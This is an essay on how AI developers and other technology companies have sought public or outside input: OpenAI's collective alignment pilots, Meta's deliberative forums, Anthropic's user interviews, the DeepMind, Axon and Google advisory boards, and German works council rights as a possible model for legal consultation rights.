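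OpenAI began using public input on model behaviour in 2025. In February, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August, with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

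The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its list of limitations suggests, random rankings would agree half the time, which makes the 80% figure less impressive. The reasoning model had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may be due to that data rather than the Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

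Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but held back on subjects including tailored political messages and erotica. The reviewers weighed risks that a person ranking four answers could not see, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people at scale. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which override the others.

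The public's answers changed the Spec. How much they changed a deployed model is harder to tell, because the Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, and the company did not compare a model before and after the amendments. It also did not show participants the final proposals, and it concedes that it may have misread what they meant.

### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta has run the longest series of these exercises, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants get briefing materials, discuss them in small online groups, question experts and give their views in surveys. The first forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. A forum on generative AI followed in October 2023, with more than 1,000 people. Another, in October 2024, had 887 participants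 from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, a much wider range of countries than Anthropic's all-American sample.

This method gives people time to think about tradeoffs, which Polis does not. Stanford also publishes the results itself, in reports such as *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), so Meta cannot hide awkward findings. But few of the findings seem to have been awkward for Meta. In 2024, participants consistently wanted AI products to be transparent and to let users control them, and a company can agree with this without changing very much.

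How Meta used the results is less clear. In April 2024, Meta said its teams were reviewing the findings of the first AI forum to help plan future work (*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, 2024). After the second, Meta promised to disclose more about how it was using the results. Stanford said it would hold calls with people from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had learned and what it was doing with their input (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). This is the closest any of these programmes comes to giving participants a reply. Meta and Stanford added it after people pointed out that it was missing, and participants whose advice Meta ignored still cannot demand an explanation.

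In November 2025, the lab ran a joint forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk work. They were wary of agents handling medical or financial matters, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

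Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these sensible and fairly specific preferences but names no product that changed as a result. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, says that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere mostly took them as confirmation of what it was already doing. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

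### Interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic ran its largest exercise over a week in December 2025, when it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries, in 70 languages, about what they hoped AI would do for them and what they feared, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Other Claude models then sorted the answers into categories. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the results.

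The most common hope was to do better work (19%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Everyone interviewed had volunteered and already used Claude, so people who have lost work to AI but never use it could not take part. The interviewer also asked about hopes first. The results therefore probably make the public look keener on AI than it is.

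Nearly 12% of the users worried that AI is too restricted, and nearly 11% worried that it is too agreeable and feeds people's delusions. Anthropic cannot fully satisfy both groups, and the interviews gave neither group a way to find out which one the company had favoured. Anthropic told users that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. It says the results inform how it builds Claude and led it to plan a study of users' wellbeing, but it doesn't describe a specific change to a model.

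### The January 2026 constitution

Anthropic did not repeat its 2023 experiment when it next rewrote Claude's constitution. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the version published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. The team did not consult the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude. The interviews had taken place only a month earlier, and Anthropic published their results two months after the constitution.

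The public might well have had views on some of the new text's positions, such as its treatment of the moral status of AI as a serious question, which Fortune (2026) called an unusual public stance for a technology company. Anthropic describes the document as its current thinking and expects to revise it, so there will be other chances to consult people. The constitution applies to Anthropic's main production models but not necessarily to those it keeps for research or internal use, so even full public control over the text might not affect some of the models that outsiders know least about.

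### Values and plans

All of these exercises asked people what they valued, wanted or feared. None of the published designs included showing participants a plan for an unreleased model or the results of its safety tests, and none entitled them to a reply. OpenAI's participants saw some model responses, but OpenAI had produced three of the four to represent different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, which was already on the market. The six companies that shared a forum were unlikely to present their release plans there, because they would have revealed them to one another.

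Asking people about their values is reasonable when writing a constitution. A company can find out whether people prefer a blunt chatbot or a tactful one without telling them its release dates. But people affected by other decisions may need information from the company. One person Anthropic interviewed, an office worker in Ukraine who is mute, had built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk to friends almost in real time. If such a program depended on a model that Anthropic was about to retire, its user would need to know the retirement date, whether the replacement would work, and whom to tell if it didn't. Asking this person about their hopes for AI would not ensure that Anthropic warned them before retiring the model.

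Similarly, OpenAI's participants could say which answer about politics they preferred, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards against mass manipulation were good enough to allow it. The company's reviewers knew more about those safeguards and made the decision. OpenAI published some of its reasons for holding back, which is more than most of these programmes offered, but it did so voluntarily and after deciding.

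### Why developers want to experiment first

Developers have a good case for experimenting with public input before they commit to acting on it. In 2023 there was no established method for turning the opinions of a thousand people into a working model. Anthropic's researchers were not sure they could have done it without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI, and they discovered the problem with the training prompts too late to fix it. If a law had required them to deploy the resulting model, they would have had to deploy it with that flaw. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project expected different decisions to need different methods, and wanted to run many pilots to find out which worked.

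The pace of technical change is another reason not to make public input binding. Meta says it bases its forums on principles so that they can inform its long-term approach as the technology changes. A binding vote on the details of one chatbot might be obsolete before the company had implemented it. It is also unclear who should hold such a vote. Huang and colleagues were careful not to claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public, and it would be odd to give a screened sample of Americans the final say over a product used worldwide.

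These are good reasons not to make a company adopt whatever a panel prefers, but much weaker reasons to deny people information or a reply. A company doesn't need a proven voting method to tell people when it will retire a model, or to explain why it rejected their advice. Siu (2025), who helps to run Meta's forums at Stanford, concludes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". The public also seems unwilling to leave decisions about AI to the companies. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) commissioned, 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, and 71% wanted the government involved.

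None of these pilots has tested a right to information and consultation on a live decision, so more of the same kind would not show whether such a right works. A developer could run a small test now by choosing one model it plans to retire, briefing representatives of the people who depend on it in confidence some weeks ahead, and answering their objections in writing before it fixes the date. It would learn whether anyone leaked the plan, how long the process took, and whether the users had spotted a problem that its staff had missed.

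## Using an outside board appointed by the company

Some technology companies have gone further than these pilots by showing their plans to outside boards before acting on them. These boards are small groups of academics, lawyers, campaigners and other experts whom the company chooses to review its work. They can read confidential papers and meet at a few days' notice, which is hard for a citizens' assembly. But the members depend on the company for their seats, and no affected group can replace them.

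DeepMind, Axon and Google had each set up an outside board by 2019. By the summer of 2022, Google had closed its board, DeepMind's had been disbanded in a corporate takeover, and most members of Axon's had resigned.

### DeepMind Health's nine reviewers

In February 2016, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, launched a health division and announced a panel of nine unpaid reviewers to scrutinise it. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff when blood tests suggest sudden damage to a patient's kidneys. A few months before the launch, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test the app.

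Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, appointed the reviewers himself. He chose experts in fields such as clinical outcomes, and said the company needed people who would "yell at us". The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said that its members had signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press at any time. They also had £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for outside experts, whom they could hire without DeepMind's approval. DeepMind covered the £9,315 they spent over that budget.

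The money paid for some useful work. A law firm read the unredacted contracts and concluded that DeepMind had handled the records only on the hospital's behalf and had not breached its agreement. Security consultants visited the data centre, tested the app, and found 11 vulnerabilities across the whole system, ten of them minor. Ergonomics specialists noticed that clinicians couldn't use the screens while wearing surgical gloves. The following year the panel objected that DeepMind was paying its patient advisers in shop vouchers instead of cash, which was hardest on the poorest of them. This work required direct investigation, but not inside knowledge of AI.

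The panel also recommended that DeepMind publish all its future contracts with public bodies. DeepMind had already put three online. In a written reply that went through the report point by point, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company promised to publish every contract it signed with the National Health Service. By June 2018 it had posted a new one, with a hospital in Yeovil, on its website. The reviewers had turned a voluntary practice into a public commitment, which is an achievement, though a smaller one than getting a reluctant company to release its documents.

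The panel came too late for the most serious problem. The patient records had been transferred before it existed, and DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced their original agreement after criticism in New Scientist and other media. In July 2017, the day before the panel's first report came out, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with data protection law when it supplied the records for testing.

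Accounts differ on how much DeepMind told the reviewers. Some members later said that it had told them less because they hadn't signed secrecy agreements. That is easy to believe, since a company would hesitate to show an unannounced plan to nine people who are free to talk to journalists. But Huppert wrote in the 2017 report that the panel had "almost unfettered access" and that DeepMind had been "very open with us". Both accounts could be accurate if the company answered whatever the reviewers asked but volunteered little.

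One small episode suggests confusion rather than concealment. Quartz reported that DeepMind got in touch after a press briefing to say that one reviewer, Eileen Burbidge, may have been "misspeaking" about whether Streams used AI. Streams did not use AI. The panel's written report was correct on this point, so at least some reviewers understood the product, but a year of access had not made it clear to all of them.

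### The takeover the reviewers had asked about

DeepMind had made several promises that the law did not require. In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen to those promises if Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google, told DeepMind to break them, or if a new chief executive lost interest. The panel recommended that DeepMind find a way to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

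In DeepMind's reply the same month, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would make the legal terms of its hospital partnerships clearer. He did not say how DeepMind's other promises could bind Alphabet. The reply was a short list of intentions, whereas the 2017 reply had addressed the recommendations one by one, which made omissions easy to spot.

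The reviewers had meanwhile accepted new terms. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on appointments, and reviewers would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. In return, each would receive £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the health service.

Five months later, on November 13, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) assured hospitals that they would keep control of their patients' data, but did not mention the panel. Many of the reviewers felt blindsided, and three had only recently been appointed. A company spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort, according to a news report carried by BIIA, *UK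 AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. The move took until September 2019, when DeepMind (2019) announced that the team had joined Google Health, so there would have been time for consultation.

This is worrying even if the company acted in good faith. The hospitals' contracts limited what DeepMind could do with patient data regardless of who owned the company, but the reviewers had a pledge and a budget that would last only as long as the company wanted reviewers. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might want to ask their hosts the question that arose in 2018, which is whether their work would continue if the company lost interest in it.

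### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to the police. By 2022 its AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Members could only advise, but the board's operating principles required the company to consult them, according to Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board. They were also paid, and under terms from 2019, a member who attended both of the year's regular meetings would have received $15,000.

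For several years the arrangement worked fairly well. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* credits the board with persuading Axon to ban facial recognition on its body cameras. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) adds that Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Police departments might well have bought both products, which suggests that the board had real influence. Members also saw what Axon was considering building and could tell legislators about it.

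Axon then brought the board Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. The members spent more than a year on it. By May 2022 the proposal was a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, and the evidence was mixed. The board also worked out safeguards, such as never letting the drone fire autonomously and requiring a police agency to get approval from its legislature before using one.

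The board voted 8–4 against the pilot even though Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. The Policing Project explains that most members accepted that the drone might save lives, but thought too many police agencies failed to enforce their own rules. Board members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, and they were starting to write a public report.

Later that month a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would install them in schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. Friedman says he begged Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan. On June 6, nine of its members resigned.

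Since only eight members had voted against the pilot, at least one of the nine must have supported it or been willing to let it proceed. Any such member could accept a Taser drone in a police standoff but evidently objected to the company announcing armed drones for schools without asking the board.

### What Axon did afterwards

Axon paused the programme, which the board's vote had not led it to do. In September 2022 it announced a replacement for the board, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads the council, although the company calls it independent. The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website and that the new council had published none there.

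The former members published a longer report on the drones in January 2023. That April, Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for the military and police. One of Sky-Hero's devices distracts people with a bang as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, and Axon argued against the proposal at length. In September 2023, the company told The Markup that it was still exploring the idea but had nothing for sale.

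The resignations won a delay, but they also used up the board's influence, because a member can resign only once. When Axon returned to the idea, the members who had resigned after studying it for a year no longer had any right to see the plans. Three members stayed, and it would be unfair to assume they were less principled, since someone has to be on the board to object to the next version.

### Google's council of eight

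Google's experiment was much shorter. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles, including facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. The members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

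Acquisti resigned within days. On April 1 a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's copy, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), lists 2,476 signatories. Floridi called James's appointment "a grave error" and hoped she would step down, according to a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

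James thought she was the one who had been wronged. In the title of her account, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she wrote that she was instead "treated with hostility".

Beyond objecting to one appointment, the employees wrote that AI's harms follow old patterns of discrimination, and that Google should therefore put people from vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is close to the case for representing affected groups. Yet it was Google's own staff who forced it to act. Trans people and immigrants outside the company had no formal way to object to the council, and would have had no formal way to use it.

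### Joanna Bryson's defence

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and another of the eight, thought that closing the council had made people less safe, especially the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf others had attacked it. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) explains that the members were about to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying or reading people, such as their posture, their laugh or the way they move a pen on a tablet. This was a good question, because a policy that covered only faces would have missed a lot.

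She also says that critics misunderstood the council's purpose. Google wanted people who knew things its staff didn't, would speak bluntly, and could discuss issues with others and change their minds. The council was not an ethics board, Google never meant it to control the company, and its members were not supposed to represent particular classes of people. By those criteria James was a reasonable choice, since Google would not have had someone like her on staff.

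Bryson is probably right that the meeting would have improved the policy. Her defence is less convincing for a council that was announced as offering "diverse perspectives" on fairness. If Google wanted a range of experts to criticise a draft, it didn't need a trans member, but it did need to explain why it had included the head of a political think tank. If it wanted to hear from people whom face recognition might harm, it should have let some of them choose a member. Google seems to have wanted credit for representation without deciding whom each member represented. According to Bryson, even the members learned one another's names from an email late in the process.

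Google also asked for little of the board's time. Bryson describes the single day on face recognition as at least a quarter of what the company expected from members, which implies about four days a year for all of its AI work.

### Facebook's votes and Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook had earlier let all its users vote on some of its policies, the opposite of using a handpicked board. A vote bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, fewer than one in a thousand did. Most voted against a package of changes that included ending the votes, but Facebook ended them anyway. Frazier fairly blames low turnout for the failure, but a threshold of about 300 million voters made failure very likely.

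The company, now called Meta, later created the Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. A special committee chose the first members, and the board has had a large part in choosing later ones. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Meta must obey the board's rulings on content.

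Meta's Oversight Board is the strongest of the company-made bodies, but its job is narrow. It can order Meta to restore a post, but it doesn't decide whether Meta should release a product. Frazier criticises the board because its members are elite lawyers, former policymakers and people from large civil society organisations, with no direct link to users. He also says it has far too little capacity for the appeals it receives, and notes that some observers think it picks cases that are in the headlines.

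| Body | Who appointed it | What the company disclosed | Was a reply owed? | Who could abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel | A founder of DeepMind; later its head of applied AI had the final say | Unredacted contracts, security systems and letters from regulators | DeepMind answered both annual reports, but left out the key point in 2018 | The company |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon's directors chose the first members | Products in development, but not the plan for schools | Axon had to consult it, but could reject its advice | Axon |
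| Google's council | Google | Nothing, because it never met | No; Google planned to publish a summary | Google |
| Facebook's user votes | Nobody; every user could vote | Proposed policy changes | The result was binding if 30% voted | Facebook |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A special committee, then largely the board itself | Material on disputed posts | Rulings on content are binding | Nobody immediately, though Meta supplies the money |

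Of the outside boards set up by Meta, Google, Axon and DeepMind, all those the company could close at will are gone. Meta's Oversight Board, which it could not close at will, has lasted. So few cases prove little, and the Oversight Board may have lasted because it deals with single posts and rarely threatens a product. None of the five boards had any say over who ran the company, unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors.

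### Design choices that might have saved them

Better design could have prevented some of this. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier sort the decisions a company has to make into five groups: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

A board's survival depends most on its legal structure. A company can make the board a separate legal entity and sign a contract with it, as Meta did. The board can then enforce the contract, although the most the company risks by breaking it is having to pay damages. A company can instead appoint a board of employees, who can get information more easily and understand how the company works, but senior managers can disband such a board at any time. The boards at DeepMind, Axon and Google combined the weaknesses of both structures. Their members were outsiders who relied on the company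 for information, and the boards were as easy to disband as an internal committee.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should usually choose the first members, because a bad start can cause the whole board to fail, and they cite Google's council as an example. The board itself should choose later members, so that the company can't gradually change its direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and a member's opinion on a product should never count as one.

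They also want boards to be able to call emergency meetings. Axon's board officially met only twice a year, with informal contact in between. That was enough for a project that took a year to consider. A right to call a meeting might have helped in the week after Uvalde, but only if Smith had been required to wait for the meeting.

A board whose decisions aren't binding has to rely on other kinds of pressure. Schuett and colleagues list publicity, resignations, employee protests, and shareholder campaigns. Axon's critics tried most of these and got a pause. At Google, employee pressure ended the council, so a board can't count on employees' support.

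Their paper is about reducing large-scale risks from AI, and it treats competence as the main criterion for membership. It recommends a diverse membership partly because a diverse group is more likely to notice an unfamiliar danger. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't address who can remove a representative who stops representing anyone. A board that picks its own successors is independent not only of the company but also of the people AI affects, such as translators, patients and people whom the police might shock with a Taser.

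Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept a powerful external board, because it would reduce their own power. If so, companies are least likely to choose the best designs, which is an argument for requiring their main features by law.

### What a legal right would have changed

Suppose in each of these cases representatives of affected groups had held a legal right to information and consultation that the company could not abolish.

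At Axon, the right would have covered the plan for schools. Smith would have had to show it to the board, wait for an opinion and answer it before committing the company. The members would probably have told him what they later said publicly, that the drones had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings. He might have dropped the idea, but Axon had rejected the board's advice before, and he could have gone ahead regardless. The right would still have kept the plan from taking the board by surprise, which might have prevented the resignations.

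Axon had already promised to consult its board, so the rule itself would hardly have changed. But the members had no one who could make Smith keep the promise. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" to ethics.

A legal right would have helped most in the DeepMind case. A duty to answer every recommendation would have forced the company to say in June 2018 whether its promises would bind Alphabet. With a duty to give notice, the company would have had to tell the reviewers about the move to Google while they could still ask for conditions. If the right had belonged to patients by law, it would have continued under the new owner, whatever Google thought of the panel's structure. Google could still have taken over Streams. The reviewers' complaint about what they were told is harder to fix, because a legal duty to disclose would need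 some rule on secrecy, and the reviewers valued their freedom to speak.

A right to information and consultation might also have helped in 2015, when the Royal Free sent the patient records to DeepMind, because it would have existed before DeepMind appointed an outside board. But the hospital might not have complied with it, since it failed to comply with the data protection law in force at the time.

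At Google, the right would have taken the choice of members away from the company. The employees could not have blamed Google for picking James, and Google could not have ended the council after nine days. But the dispute might have continued, because a religious or conservative organisation that qualified to nominate a member could have chosen someone with much the same views, and the other members would have had to work with her. A body made up only of affected groups might also have had no place for Bryson, whose question about posture and pen strokes came from her expertise. It would have needed a budget to hire someone like her, as DeepMind's reviewers did.

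A legal right would have stopped Facebook from abolishing its votes, but it could not have made hundreds of millions of people read a privacy policy.

It is also hard to decide when a duty to consult should begin, and Axon's executives could have taken advantage of that. In April 2023 the company was still describing armed robots as an "early concept". If the duty begins only when a company adopts a plan, a chief executive can announce an idea on television, watch the share price and the reaction, and say truthfully that nothing has been decided. But if it applies to every idea, engineers would have to consult someone before sketching a drone. Axon found a workable point with Project ION, which it showed to the board well before the pilot, when nobody was in a hurry.

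## Using the works council as a template

Axon could decide for itself when an idea had become a plan worth showing to its board. A German employer that wants to change how its staff work, by contrast, must tell their elected works council while it is still planning, and since 2021 the law has said explicitly that this includes plans to use AI. The employer also cannot close the council. Only a labour court can dissolve it, and only for a grave breach of its duties.

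### The supervisory board and the works council

German employees have a say through two institutions, according to IAB-Forum, a German labour-research publication. One is the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a large company's top managers. A 1952 law gave employees a third of the seats (German History in Documents and Images, *Works Constitution Act*, 1952). They now have half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

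The other institution is the works council, which deals directly with a workplace's managers. The current Works Constitution Act sets out its powers. The details here come from the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation, *Works Constitution Act* (2001), which includes amendments up to September 2022.

A works council is a better model for outsiders than a board seat. It must cooperate with the employer, but it acts for the staff, and the law specifies what it may demand for each kind of decision. Everyone on a supervisory board owes a duty to the company, so a translator with a seat would have to weigh the company's interests against those of other translators.

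### Electing a council

Suppose a translation agency in Leipzig with 240 employees wants to buy a system that drafts each translation for a human to correct. The system is built on a frontier developer's model. It will also log how long each translator takes and how much of each draft they change, and managers will see the figures every week.

The agency's staff can elect a works council, as they could in almost any workplace with five or more permanent employees. Everyone aged 16 or over can vote, except executives who can hire and fire on their own authority. This includes temporary workers lent to the agency by another employer for more than three months. Voters elect nine members, the number set for a workplace of this size, by secret ballot every four years. The employer pays for the election. Members receive no fee, but they do the council's work in paid hours. If a member badly neglects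 the job, a quarter of the voters can ask a labour court to remove her.

However, in a workplace without a council, three employees or a trade union usually have to call a meeting to start the process, and in most workplaces nobody does. A study by an employer-friendly institute, cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, found that only 7% of workplaces have a council. Because these are mostly large, their councils represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996. According to heise online's *Digitalization & AI*, employers also obstructed or tried to obstruct about 21% of first-time elections between 2020 and 2022, although obstruction can carry a year in prison. Employees who share a workplace often fail to set up a council, and freelancers scattered across several countries will find it harder.

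### From the first plan to the expert's report

Once the agency has a plan to use the system, section 90 of the Act requires it to tell the council, hand over the necessary documents and discuss the effects on the staff. The discussion must come early enough for the council's suggestions and objections to influence the plan, though the Act doesn't set a number of days.

This rule is better than a fixed notice period in one respect, because a month's notice is useless if the agency has already signed a three-year licence, while a week may be plenty before a small trial. But people can argue about what counts as a plan. A manager who is comparing quotes probably has one, though probably not one who has only watched a demonstration at a trade fair.

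Section 80 is broader, requiring the employer to give the council timely and comprehensive information for all its duties and to show it any document it needs whenever it asks. The council could demand the supplier's description of what the system logs and who can see the logs. It can also ask about people who work for the agency without an employment contract, although most of them have no vote.

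A works council may not understand the documents an AI supplier provides. Section 80(3) of Germany's Works Constitution Act lets the council call in an outside expert, but for most subjects it has to show that it needs one. JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains that a mid-2021 amendment added AI to three provisions of the Act, including this one. The law now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* says the purpose is to help councils understand complex technical questions and take part in shaping the outcome.

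The employer pays for the expert, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. The council still has to agree the details with the employer, so the agency can negotiate the fee or the choice of expert, but it can no longer argue that no expert is needed.

### The economic committee and secrecy

Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also have an economic committee, which the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation calls a finance committee. The works council appoints three to seven employees to it, and they meet management every month. Under section 106, management must tell them about the company's finances, its investment plans, new working methods and any plan to cut or move operations.

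They also hear about a possible takeover, including the buyer's plans for the business and how these will affect employees. DeepMind's reviewers would have found this information useful in 2018.

The employer can withhold documents from this committee if sharing them would put trade secrets at risk. If the members think the employer is withholding too much, they can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which decides what the employer has to disclose.

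Section 79 covers secrets that the employer does share. Works council members may not reveal or exploit a trade or business secret that they learned through their position, provided the employer has expressly told them it is confidential. The duty therefore doesn't cover ordinary information that the employer labels confidential, or secrets that it never said were confidential. Members may still discuss the secret with one another and with the employees' representatives on the supervisory board. Anyone who leaks it to outsiders faces up to a year in prison, or up to two if they did it for money. The expert has the same duty of confidentiality.

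### Rights that inform and rights that block

After the discussion that section 90 requires, the agency can sign the contract over the council's objections without explaining itself in writing. German law does require an employer to give reasons when it finds a council's own proposals for protecting jobs inadequate, and those reasons must be in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees.

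The table sets out the main rights at the agency and what happens if it ignores them.

| Section | What it covers | Strength | If the agency ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Documents about the system, and an expert to assess it | Information | A court can order disclosure |
| 90 | The plan to use AI and its effects on the work | Information and consultation | A court can order both; fine of up to €10,000 for failing to inform |
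| 106 | Investment, restructuring and takeovers | Information and consultation, through the economic committee | The conciliation committee rules on disclosure; fine of up to €10,000 |
| 87 | Technology that monitors staff, rules on conduct, health protection | Co-decision | A court can stop the system |
| 94 and 95 | Criteria for assessing staff, or for choosing whom to hire, move or dismiss | Co-decision | A court can stop the agency from using the criteria |
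| 102 | Each dismissal | Consultation | The dismissal is void |
| 111 and 112 | Major changes that could seriously harm staff | Information and consultation, plus compensation that the council can force | Fine of up to €10,000; dismissed staff can claim compensation |

Section 87 gives the council its strongest power over the new system. It lists 14 subjects on which employer and council must agree, including technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Covington applies this to any AI capable of monitoring, so the agency would have to reach an agreement before using the system, even if it said it only wanted the log for billing. If it went ahead without one, the council could ask a labour court for an injunction.

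Even so, the council can co-decide only on the logging, not on the AI itself. If the agency bought a version that kept no record of individuals, the right to co-decide on monitoring would probably no longer apply. The system could then take over most of the drafting, which is likely what the translators fear most, and the council would only have a right to be heard. Other parts of section 87 might still apply, for instance if correcting machine drafts all day damaged people's health.

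### When the two sides disagree

If the agency and the council can't agree about the log, either can take the matter to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose an independent chair together. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court picks one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they talk again and then vote with the chair.

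Because the two sides have equal numbers, the chair will often have the deciding vote, so both sides have a reason to bring a proposal that a neutral person could accept. The committee might allow the log but let managers see only monthly totals for each team. Its decision replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach, and the employer pays for the proceedings. Either side can go to court within two weeks if it thinks the committee exceeded its powers.

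Co-decision in Germany is therefore weaker than a veto. The council can hold up the system only until it agrees or the committee decides. In return for this procedure, the council may not call a strike, which is organised labour's usual means of pressure.

Suppose the system works well and the agency decides to cut 40 jobs. Under section 111 it must first inform the council and discuss the plan. The two sides then negotiate whether and how to make the cuts, but the council can't force an outcome, so it can't prevent them. Unless the company is less than four years old, the council can force a compensation scheme, which makes the cuts more expensive. The conciliation committee will impose the scheme if necessary.

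The agency must also consult the council about every individual dismissal. The council has a week to object to an ordinary dismissal and three days to object to one without notice. If it doesn't respond in time to an ordinary dismissal, its silence counts as consent. If the agency doesn't consult the council, the dismissal is void. This is the most effective consultation right in the Act, and it needs no fine because an employer gains nothing by ignoring it.

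An employer that withholds information about a planned change, or gives it late, risks a fine of at most €10,000. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion takes in that much about every six seconds. Injunctions and delays are likely to worry a large employer far more.

### Complaints about speed

Employers also complain about delay. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that in September 2026 their national federation, the BDA, asked for deadlines on negotiations and for employers to be allowed to make provisional decisions alone in especially urgent cases. The BDA says that codetermination holds up even new work equipment and rules on health protection. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, rejected the proposals the next day and argued that works councils needed strengthening (Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall*, 2026).

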